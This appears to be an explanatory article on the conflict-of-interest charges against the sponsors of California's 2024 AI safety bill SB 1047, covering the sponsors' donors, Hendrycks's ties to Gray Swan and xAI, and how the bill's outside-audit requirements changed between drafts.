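# Conflict-of-interest allegations against the sponsors of California's AI safety bill SB 1047

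## The bill, its sponsors and the meaning of a conflict of interest

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy charity that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks directs. During the campaign over the bill, critics charged that people behind it stood to gain from it. The most specific charge concerned Hendrycks, who held a stake in Gray Swan AI, a startup selling tools that test and protect AI models. Whether his stake was a conflict of interest depends on what the bill required, who shaped it, and what the term means.

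### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by giving a covered model a large amount of further training at a cost above $10 million. Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable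 risk of critical harm remained.

Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stressed that the bill did not require developers to get a license to release a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a month after the Legislature passed it.

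### Author and sponsors

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". This confuses people who follow federal politics, because in Congress, as Micheli explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024), "sponsor" means the legislator whose name is on the bill. A group that sponsors a California bill has no vote on it, but typically brings an idea, or even finished wording, to a member willing to introduce it. It is therefore ordinary for an interest group to give a legislator draft language, and it was not a sign of impropriety that SB 1047's sponsors had views on its wording.

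The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, named the three sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that teenagers founded to give young people a voice on AI. Economic Security California Action is a progressive nonprofit concerned mainly with who shares the benefits of technology. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies partly on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, Economic Security California Action came up with CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and others, and someone struck a deal to combine the two sets of proposals in one bill. The group's director, Teri Olle, praised SB 1047 as a check on the "outsized influence" of Big Tech in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's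 office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. In the same release, Hendrycks talked about the risk of critical harm from more powerful models.

CAIS itself was not a sponsor. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, and the Action Fund is a separate affiliate under section 501(c)(4). Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said in May 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast debate about the bill, that policymakers, including Wiener, had been sending CAIS enquiries. He said CAIS wanted a separate organisation for direct policy work that a 501(c)(3) cannot do. Calvin slightly overstated the restriction, since a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities, but a 501(c)(4) may lobby much more.

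Hendrycks directed the charity, but its affiliate sponsored the bill, so his role should be described with some care. Despite this separation, he was closely associated with the bill. He defended it publicly from shortly after its introduction and testified for it in July.

### Who approached whom

The order of events bears on whether the sponsors thought up the bill or joined one already under way. Wiener has said he began work on it in early 2023 and formally published an outline that September, to get comments from companies, academics and activists. He gave this account in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), an interview for the Lawfare podcast. Calvin told much the same story to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with close ties to the AI safety community, in August 2024. In his version Wiener first put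 out an "intent bill", meaning a statement of goals without the detail, and then went looking for organisations to help turn it into full legislation. He contacted all three future sponsors. (In May Calvin had dated the intent bill to the middle of 2023, not September. The two men are presumably describing the same document.)

The record is slightly unclear about when in this sequence the Action Fund was founded. Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication that was critical of the bill, ran an article in July 2024 on Hendrycks's possible conflict and later corrected its chronology. Calvin had told the publication that the Action Fund was created after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". According to the corrected article, Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then approached the Action Fund about co-sponsoring. This differs slightly from Calvin's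 account, in which the talk of co-sponsorship came before the Action Fund existed. Most likely, Calvin was using "us" loosely to mean both organisations.

In both versions, Wiener made the first contact, which counts against the idea that CAIS conceived the bill and then recruited a senator to carry it. People who worry about AI risk may still have influenced him before then. Calvin said Wiener became interested through conversations in San Francisco, and Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that an ex-girlfriend of his once went to Wiener's office to explain the problem. Neither Calvin nor Alexander describes CAIS as involved at that stage.

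### Who wrote it

Pirate Wires asserted that the Action Fund effectively wrote the bill. Calvin said that the sponsors gave technical advice and that Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions about what went in.

The two claims differ less than they seem to. The machine transcript of Calvin's answer on The Cognitive Revolution is garbled, but it includes a phrase about amendments to the bill's language that the tidier quotation in Pirate Wires leaves out. By August he was telling 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had worked on "putting additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. That is a substantial role, since the senator's staff probably relied on the specialists when deciding such things as how to define a covered model or what a safety protocol should contain.

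Still, "in all but name" goes further than the evidence supports. Pirate Wires produced no draft, email or witness; its main evidence on the drafting was Calvin's own description of the work. Calvin also said Wiener was unusually involved in the details, though Calvin had an obvious reason to say so. The Legislature's own lawyers formally draft every bill and amendment, but that doesn't show whose ideas were in the text. Others also influenced the text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed an exemption and reworked the proposed regulator in June, and Wiener accepted further changes that summer at the request of Anthropic, one of the AI companies the bill would have regulated.

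Who wrote the bill, though, matters less to a charge of conflict of interest than Pirate Wires implied. An adviser whose suggestions often end up in a law has enough influence that any private interest is worth asking about. By Calvin's own account, the sponsors had that much influence.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could distort a person's judgement in a role where others rely on it. A person can have one without having done anything wrong.

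A city engineer who owns shares in a paving company has an actual conflict of interest when choosing between bids that include one from that company. The conflict is potential if the company works only in other cities but might bid in the engineer's city next year. It is apparent if the engineer sold the shares long ago but residents don't know about the sale and have reason to suspect favouritism. An apparent conflict can do damage because residents trust the decision less, whether or not their suspicion is right.

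Much of the argument over SB 1047 concerned a potential conflict of interest. When the allegation appeared, the bill was not yet law and Gray Swan had only just launched publicly. Pirate Wires accordingly wrote of what "could be a significant conflict of interest" and said Hendrycks "could stand to benefit financially".

The usual remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure, recusal and divestment. Disclosure leaves the interest in place but lets other people discount the advice. Recusal takes the person out of the decision, which suits a judge or a commissioner better than a campaigner, who would have to stop campaigning. Divestment, or giving up the stake, removes the interest but cannot change advice the person has already given. In practice, someone in Hendrycks's position could disclose the stake, give it up, or leave the bill to colleagues.

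### What California law required

Under California's Political Reform Act, as the Fair Political Practices Commission explains it, an official has a disqualifying conflict of interest when a decision will foreseeably have a material effect on the official's finances. The rule covers effects on any business in which the official has invested $2,000 or more, or is a director, officer, employee or manager, even without owning shares. The effect on the business need not be likely, but it must be a realistic possibility and more than hypothetical. An official with such a conflict may not make the decision, take part in it or use the office to influence it. The Commission says the rule is meant to prevent the appearance of impropriety as well as actual bias.

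The final text of SB 1047 created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations under the act. The bill's own conflict-of-interest rule applied only to the board's members, who could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated.

Lobbyists have different duties, mostly about disclosure. They must register, take an ethics course and file periodic reports, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Rules*. The organisations that employ them must also file reports. *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, a Commission regulation, requires those reports to cover payments to lobbyists, payments to lobbying firms and other payments to influence legislation. Its list of payments has no item for the private investments of an organisation's staff.

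The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) also lists outright bans: a lobbyist may not deceive an official about a material fact, give an official gifts worth more than $10 in a month, or accept payment that depends on whether a bill passes. The ban on contingent pay is closest to this case, because owning shares in a company that would do better if a bill became law creates a somewhat similar incentive. But a shareholding is not a fee for lobbying, and the list contains no ban on owning shares in a business that a bill might help.

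A sponsor's director may not count as a lobbyist. An employee who lobbies only for their employer qualifies after spending at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month in direct contact with officials. The Fair Political Practices Commission gives the example of a trade association's executive director who spends several hours meeting legislative staff and does not qualify. Its manual also excludes employees who speak to officials as subject experts alongside the employer's registered lobbyist. A researcher who testifies at a hearing and defends a bill online could easily fall short of the one-third threshold.

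Under California's conflict-of-interest and lobbying rules, a director of a sponsoring organisation who privately held shares in a company that the bill might benefit did not have to disclose the shares, sell them or step back from the bill. A charity's directors owe it a duty of loyalty under separate law, but that duty protects the charity, not the Legislature or the public.

### What a charge has to show

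No legal rule applied, so the charge against Hendrycks was an ethical one. Assessing it requires knowing how much say he had over the bill's content, as distinct from how prominently he defended it. It also requires knowing what stake he owned, when he acquired it and what he might have made from it. Whether SB 1047 would have raised the stake's value also matters, and that depends on what developers would have had to buy and whether Gray Swan sold it.

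Those three can establish a conflict, but showing that the stake changed the bill is a separate and harder task. A person who believes that dangerous models need testing might start a testing company and support a testing law for the same reason, so doing both proves little about whether one led to the other. Better evidence would be a clause that the sponsors asked for, that favoured the company, and that their stated aims do not explain.

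## Charges about donors and advisory posts, 2023 to June 2024

The first charges concerned the donors behind the AI safety movement, not Gray Swan, and began before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Fortune (2023) repeated the story, calling the influence covert and stressing the organisation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Washington's attention from harms that AI was already causing to long-term risks.

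A few months later, Politico's Brendan Bordelon turned to CAIS itself. In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, he reported that CAIS and the similarly named Center for AI Policy had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each had spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying between October and December. Critics saw this as a "well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition". Critics of SB 1047 soon made the opposite charge about regulation, accusing CAIS of wanting far too much, but the charge about competition persisted.

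Semafor raised the subject in connection with SB 1047 on 5 June, in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024). It reported that people connected to Elon Musk were backing the bill, and that CAIS had received millions of dollars from Moskovitz. In July Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things", according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman 2024). EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many AI safety groups and donors have ties to it. The list included groups funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

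Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, made the fullest version of the charge in August. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published in Pirate Wires, he argued that effective altruists had cultivated Wiener for years, that their money had built up CAIS, and that CAIS had then in effect drafted the bill.

These critics tended to conflate three claims: that a donor shares a sponsor's beliefs, that the donor steers the sponsor, and that the donor profits from the law. Each needs different evidence, and only the last is a charge of financial conflict of interest.

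### Who paid the sponsors

Pirate Wires put Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at around $10 million. The grant records give a total of $12,485,288, in four grants:

- $5,160,000 in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*.
- $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.
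- $4,025,729 in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*.
- $1,866,559 in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

The first three total $10.6 million, so Pirate Wires' figure was about right for spring 2023 but somewhat low by the time of the bill.

CAIS had other large donors. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, before collapsing that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The bankrupt company was seeking a subpoena for details of the payments. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* also show $2.5 million in 2023 and 2024 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for other donors, and $333,333 in 2024 from OpenAI's nonprofit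 for safety research.

All of that went to the charity. The Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, had a separate, much smaller budget. It reported revenue of $718,870 in 2023 and $3,577,153 in 2024 on its 2024 tax return, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces. It spent $2.4 million in 2024, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists and $476,914 on lawyers, for federal as well as state work. The public copy of the return omits the donors' names, as the law allows.

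The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of Tallinn's giving, fills much of the gap by publishing what he gives through it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $600,000 for the Action Fund in its round for the second half of 2023. Its *Initiative Committee* page lists another $1 million for 2024. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) adds $1,621,000 from a round late that year, of which the fund had already paid $1,120,000 as an advance.

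| Donor and period | To CAIS | To the Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022–23 | $12.49 million | – |
| FTX, 2022 | at least $6.5 million | – |
| Jaan Tallinn, 2023 | $0.91 million | $0.60 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, 2024 | $2.45 million | $2.62 million |
| OpenAI's nonprofit, 2024 | $0.33 million | – |

If the money arrived in the year of each announcement, Tallinn supplied more than 80 percent of the Action Fund's revenue in 2023. In 2024 he supplied between 60 and 75 percent of its donations, depending on when the last instalment was due. Tallinn was probably the most important donor to the Action Fund itself, although critics concentrated on Open Philanthropy.

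The tax return also shows that Hendrycks was the Action Fund's unpaid president in 2024, working five hours a week. He therefore held senior office in both organisations, so their legal separation does little to distance him from the bill.

Much less is known about the other two sponsors. Encode Justice got its first funding from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile by a conservative watchdog. Hopelab lists the group among the youth organisations that shared a $2 million fund for responsible technology, and Tallinn's late-2024 round gave it another $50,000. Nobody seems to have documented who funded Economic Security California Action in these years, and the critics made no charge about its donors. Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". At least one sponsor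 therefore supported the bill for different reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists bought the campaign.

### Shared beliefs and control

The donors clearly agreed with CAIS. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on risks from advanced AI and openly described CAIS's work as research, field-building and advocacy to reduce existential risk. People normally fund advocacy they agree with; those who care about rivers, for example, give to groups that campaign for clean rivers. Tan's remark amounts only to the claim that the donors shared CAIS's views.

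Five organisations with one donor are weaker evidence of broad support than five with separate donors, so a legislator would reasonably want to know whether a bill's supporters share a donor. Commentators' funding matters too. Tallinn gave the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz an unconditional $200,000 in 2024, the same year Mowshowitz defended the bill at length, including in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. Alexander was one of six people who advised on the main part of Tallinn's late-2024 round, which assigned most of the Action Fund's $1,621,000. Both men had been writing about AI risk for years, so the money is a poor explanation of their views, but readers of their accounts of the bill should know about it.

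Control is a different matter, and here the evidence is thin. No critic produced an email, a grant condition or a witness showing that a donor told CAIS or the Action Fund what to put in SB 1047. Most of the grants were for general support, meaning that the recipient decided how to spend them. Open Philanthropy called its October 2023 grant an "exit grant", intended to cover about a year of operations. A donor on its way out has little hold over what a group does next. (The timing also means that Open Philanthropy's money was helping to run CAIS for most of the bill's life, so it would be wrong to say that the donor had nothing to do with the campaign.)

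OpenAI's nonprofit gave CAIS a third of a million dollars in the same year that OpenAI opposed the bill, but CAIS continued to support it.

The strongest case for donor control concerns Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee, which made the $1 million gift, approaches groups it thinks can advance its priorities, sometimes with projects of its own, rather than waiting for applications. The gift to the Action Fund was for general support, and the fund's list does not mention SB 1047. But an organisation that gets most of its money from one person has reason to consider what that person wants, even without instructions. This influence is real but very hard to distinguish from agreement, because Tallinn presumably chose the Action Fund for doing what it would have done anyway.

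Ball suggested a second link, through Wiener. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the movement to build more housing, Wiener's best-known cause. By Ball's account, $500,000 of it had gone to California YIMBY by the time it sponsored Wiener's 2021 housing law, SB 10. Ball inferred that Wiener and effective altruists had had open lines of communication for years.

They may have been, but the grants went to a housing group, and Ball cites no occasion when anyone at Open Philanthropy raised AI with Wiener. A funder and a politician who both want more housing will end up with friends in common. That could explain why Wiener was willing to listen to people worried about AI, but it doesn't explain what he put in the bill.

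### Donors with shares in Anthropic

The donors' investments make the charge more serious. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX bought a $500 million stake the following year. So three of CAIS's largest funders had invested in one of the few companies that SB 1047 would have regulated.

Critics of AI regulation had long warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Applied to SB 1047, the argument was roughly that safety protocols, audits and legal risk cost money, which a company with billions of dollars can absorb more easily than a challenger can. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a rival without one. The bill would also have made developers answer for some modified versions of their models, which might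 have discouraged Meta from releasing its models for anyone to download and adapt. Startups that used those free models would then have had to pay for a closed one, such as Anthropic's. According to this argument, Anthropic's shares would gain value and the people funding the bill's sponsor would benefit.

Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI companies and spending the returns on AI safety. He accepts that this can be fairly criticized, but argues that Anthropic would have raised the money without him. Under this policy, if Anthropic becomes more valuable, there is more money for groups like the Action Fund, so the incentive exists even if he keeps none of the returns.

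Parts of the mechanism are plausible. Venture capitalists told Wiener that companies would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what others did with them, and the venture firm General Catalyst told Semafor that it had "ongoing concerns" about harm to open-source AI. The effect on small companies is less convincing. The main duties applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, and a startup that can spend that much can afford a safety protocol. Hendrycks also said that most companies were already doing safety testing under President Biden's 2023 executive order, and that the bill would turn this into law. If so, the bill would have given Anthropic less of an edge.

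Anthropic's own conduct is the best test of these charges, because the company knew its interests better than the critics did. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that the kind of regulation in SB 1047 was coming too early, and that the industry should first reach a consensus on responsible scaling policies, meaning safety commitments that tighten as models become more capable. In July the company wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill only if he amended it. It asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen the largest models, and to sharply limit the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. It also asked him to remove the rules on uniform pricing and the requirement that cloud providers check their customers. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to the governor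 in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic asked for a weaker regulator and looser conditions for entry, whereas a company that wanted regulation to shut out competitors would more likely have asked for the opposite. Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, since a company can lobby to lighten its own burden while preferring a law that suits it to no law. But the changes it sought would have lightened the burden on every covered developer, including its rivals. Anthropic also declined to support the initial bill, which is some evidence against the claim that the donors were using CAIS to get Anthropic a favourable law.

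The other companies' positions also don't fit the capture theory well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and trade groups representing Amazon and Google had already come out against it by June. Google and Amazon had each invested far more in Anthropic than Tallinn or Moskovitz had. Although both had AI businesses to protect, neither acted as if it expected the bill to make its Anthropic stake much more valuable. Moskovitz's financial interests were also mixed, because his fortune came from Facebook, now Meta.

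Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that the opposition of three of the biggest AI companies proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". Their opposition refutes the claim that the large companies jointly wanted the bill as a barrier against startups, but not the narrower claim about Anthropic, which has to be judged by Anthropic's behaviour.

Tallinn and Moskovitz did own shares that gave them a financial interest in how California regulated AI, but it is unclear whether they would have profited from SB 1047. The bill could have raised or lowered the value of their shares, and no critic tried to estimate the effect. Legislators were also relying on the sponsors' judgement, not the donors'. The donors' interest could have distorted the bill only through CAIS or the Action Fund, and there is little evidence that the donors controlled either group.

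### Hendrycks, xAI and Musk

xAI, Musk's AI company, was the exception among the large developers, supporting the bill outright. Hendrycks had been its safety adviser since Musk launched it in July 2023.

According to Time, the CAIS newsletter had warned that a new AI company from Musk would probably intensify competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to handle safety, which led to his recruitment. He said he did not meet Musk until late in the interviews. He also said he took a salary of $1 a year and held no equity in xAI, to avoid conflicts of interest. He later said he had turned equity down. He said he joined because Musk's resources would make xAI a leading company anyway, and he preferred to be advising it.

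Semafor's June report linked Musk to the bill's backers through this post and through the millions he had donated to the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation that supported the bill. Neither link shows that Musk had any part in SB 1047. The institute was not a sponsor. It was one of two funders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2023 round, but it gave nothing to CAIS or the Action Fund in that round. In the rest of the article, Hendrycks and Wiener both talked about a different matter, the danger that Donald Trump, who was courting Musk, would undo federal AI policy if he won the election.

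Musk publicly endorsed the bill in late August. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit. If Alexander was right, Hendrycks influenced Musk, the reverse of what Semafor's readers might have suspected.

xAI was building the computing capacity to train models that would fall under SB 1047. It would have had more work to do to comply than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published safety frameworks when xAI had not. This weakens the argument that xAI stood to gain from the law because a company trying to catch up might welcome rules that slow the leaders down.

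With no shares and a token salary, Hendrycks had almost nothing to gain financially if xAI did well. He still had a relationship to protect, along with access to one of the richest people in the world, and anyone who advises a regulated company while helping to shape the regulation has divided loyalties whatever the salary. The usual worry is that such an adviser will go easy on the company, but the bill Hendrycks supported would have put xAI under the same duties as its competitors. His post had also been public since the company's launch, so anyone hearing his advice on SB 1047 could allow for it. Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly in June 2024.

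## How outside audits became compulsory in the bill, February to September 2024

Two duties in SB 1047 might have led developers to buy from a company that sells testing tools. The bill required developers to test their own models for dangerous abilities, and later versions also required them to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance with the law. The testing duty was in the bill from the day Wiener introduced it. An Assembly committee's amendments made the audits compulsory in June 2024, and nothing in that committee's published analysis suggests that the sponsors asked for the change.

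### Audits "as appropriate", February to early June

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill, from the one Wiener introduced on 7 February to the one the Legislature sent to the governor in September. The first, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), already required a developer's safety protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. This meant an ability to help someone cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The developer also had to carry out "capability testing" after training the model, but it could do all of this with its own staff.

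The same text mentioned outside audits in two places but did not firmly require them in either. Senior staff were to be responsible for "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate", which seems to have let developers decide whether to use outsiders. The proposed Frontier Model Division was to set up a process for accrediting third parties who could certify that a developer followed best practice, but no clause required developers to get certified.

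By 16 April the process had become "optional", according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The new word made it explicit that the scheme was voluntary but changed little in practice. The 5 June text still included both "optional" and "as appropriate".

These early drafts are the best evidence for the suspicion that the sponsors were planning a market for auditors. The sponsors had supplied technical detail for the bill, according to Nathan Calvin, and the bill provided for accredited outside auditors from the start. But the scheme was voluntary, which made it a weak way to create customers for auditors.

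The February text also referred to outside testers in two places. The developer's tests had to allow for modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities", which is close to a description of red teaming. And a developer could not call a risk unforeseeable if a "capability-testing organization" cited by the authorities had already identified it. The June amendments removed the reference to testing organisations, and the enrolled bill, the final version that went to the governor, does not mention the outside experts. Neither clause would have forced a developer to hire anyone, but if the sponsors had been trying to steer business towards a red-teaming company, they would have wanted to keep both.

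### The committee's amendments of 18 June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, heard the bill on 18 June. Its staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), shows the committee's changes marked on the 5 June text.

From 1 January 2028, a developer would have had to "obtain a certificate of compliance from a third party auditor" accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a covered model. The committee deleted "optional" from the accreditation clause and "as appropriate" from the clause on audits. According to the analysis, the amendments keep the accreditation process "but make third party auditing mandatory".

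This requirement was stronger than the one in the final bill. A developer could not have released its model without a certificate, so an accredited auditor would have had something like a veto. The committee recognized that the power to accredit auditors would let the Division determine "how strictly to enforce compliance", and partly for that reason it put the Division under a new five-member board, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community.

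The committee also widened the testing duty. Under the 5 June text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's other requirements by certifying that its model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. The committee abolished this "limited duty exemption", so every developer of a covered model would have had to assess its risks. One reason was a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, that developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when they could not yet know. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a bill that treated large models as inherently risky.

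### Whether the sponsors asked for compulsory audits

The analysis presents the audit requirement as the committee's own amendment. It gives no specific reason for the requirement, but opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". That warning would be a natural reason to want an outsider to check the companies' work.

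The analysis also quotes letters of support from two of the three sponsors. The CAIS Action Fund wrote about "sensible guardrails" and a more level playing field for academics and startups. Encode Justice wrote about safeguards for models larger than any then in public use. Neither passage mentions audits, but the extracts are short and would not show a request made in a meeting or phone call. The sponsors evidently communicated with the committee about the wording, since the analysis reports what "the author and sponsors" meant by another clause, which concerns harms that a model makes easier to cause.

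Bauer-Kahan's later record makes it more likely that the idea of compulsory audits came from her committee, without prompting from SB 1047's sponsors. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that in July 2025 her committee added compulsory outside audits to Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53. She also carried a bill, AB 1405, that would have made AI auditors enrol with the state.

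The sponsors presumably welcomed the change, or at least did not resist it, and they kept supporting the bill. But their continued support after a committee strengthened the bill is much weaker evidence of self-interest than asking for the clause would be.

### July and August: an earlier date and no state accreditation

The next revision, on 3 July, drew little comment about audits. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, a hostile summary, mentioned the $100 million training-cost threshold and said that the revision "does little else". Its complaints concerned criminal liability, open-source models and political control of the new regulator. They did not include audits, which suggests that at least some opponents did not yet regard audits as a major part of the bill.

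The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with audits still in it, according to SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024). Four days later, the education technology magazine THE Journal reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) that the bill would require developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, beginning on 1 January 2028. This version kept the committee's date but replaced the certificate with a yearly audit.

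The text of 22 August has 1 January 2026 instead. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* sets it beside the enrolled bill, and the audit clauses match. So the date moved forward by two years in the summer amendments, most likely in one of the two August revisions, on the 19th or the 22nd. (THE Journal may have been working from the July text.)

| Version | Outside audits | State accreditation of auditors |
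|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | "as appropriate" | Planned, with no duty to use it |
| 16 April and 5 June | "as appropriate" | "optional" |
| 18 June, committee amendments | Certificate needed before use or release, from 2028 | Compulsory |
| As THE Journal described it on 19 August | Yearly, from 2028 | Not mentioned |
| 22 August and enrolled bill | Yearly, from 2026 | None |

Nobody seems to have explained the new date publicly, but it probably changed because the reason for waiting no longer applied. The committee's version needed a new state office to write standards and accredit auditors before anyone could comply, which would have taken years. In August Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, and gave some of its work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would write rules for audits but not accredit auditors. Accreditation was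 certainly out of the bill by 22 August, and may have been out as early as 3 July, since THE Journal's description does not mention it.

That explains why an earlier date became possible, but not why anyone wanted it. Wiener also weakened the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and he may have brought the audits forward to compensate, though this is a guess. Whatever the reason, the earlier date has little bearing on the charge against Hendrycks, who had given up his stake in Gray Swan in July.

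The summer changes would have given would-be auditors work two years sooner. But auditors would have lost their power to delay a release, and without accreditation, any competent outside firm could have competed for the business.

### What developers would have had to buy

The enrolled bill makes the developer responsible for testing throughout. It does not require the developer to use outside testers or buy any particular tool.

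The duty could still have created business, since a developer might have bought software that attacks a model automatically, hired red-teamers, or commissioned specialists to measure how much a model helps with making a biological weapon. The bill also required "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, so developers might also have bought filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Gray Swan's products, which test and protect models, fit these duties better than they fit the audit.

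It is less certain how much of that business would have been new. According to the committee's analysis, the risk assessments resembled "procedures these developers already claim to implement". A company that already spends heavily on red teaming might have changed only its record-keeping. But a developer facing penalties and an outside audit has more reason to test thoroughly, and an independent tester's results may look better in court than those of its own staff.

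The audit is a different service that mostly involves reading documents and interviewing people. Under the enrolled bill, the auditor would have had to assess the developer's steps to comply, list any violations it found, recommend improvements, and examine the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. An accounting or consulting firm could do much of this with some technical help. An auditor might rerun a few of the developer's tests, and might pay for tools to do so, but the bill did not require it.

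SB 1047 required developers to do safety testing and to hire an outside auditor, but it did not require them to hire outsiders for the testing. Critics who said the bill would force companies to buy safety testing from outsiders combined these two separate requirements.

### How independent the auditors had to be

The enrolled bill called for "an independent audit" by "a third-party auditor that conducts audits consistent with best practices for auditors". It did not define "independent" or "third-party". The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors. This arrangement gives an auditor some reason to avoid upsetting its client.

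The Government Operations Agency was to fill the gap by 1 January 2027 with binding rules to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. The Board of Frontier Models, by then enlarged to nine members, would have had to approve them. Because the audits began in 2026, developers and auditors could have had a year with no more guidance than "best practices". That gap is a cost of the earlier date. (The audit clause also cites the wrong subdivision for these rules, probably because a late amendment changed the numbering.)

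Some protections did not depend on the agency:

- The auditor would have had access to the developer's unredacted material.
- The developer would have had to publish the audit report, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and information that was confidential by law, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.
- An auditor could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report.
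- Auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly would have faced civil penalties, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

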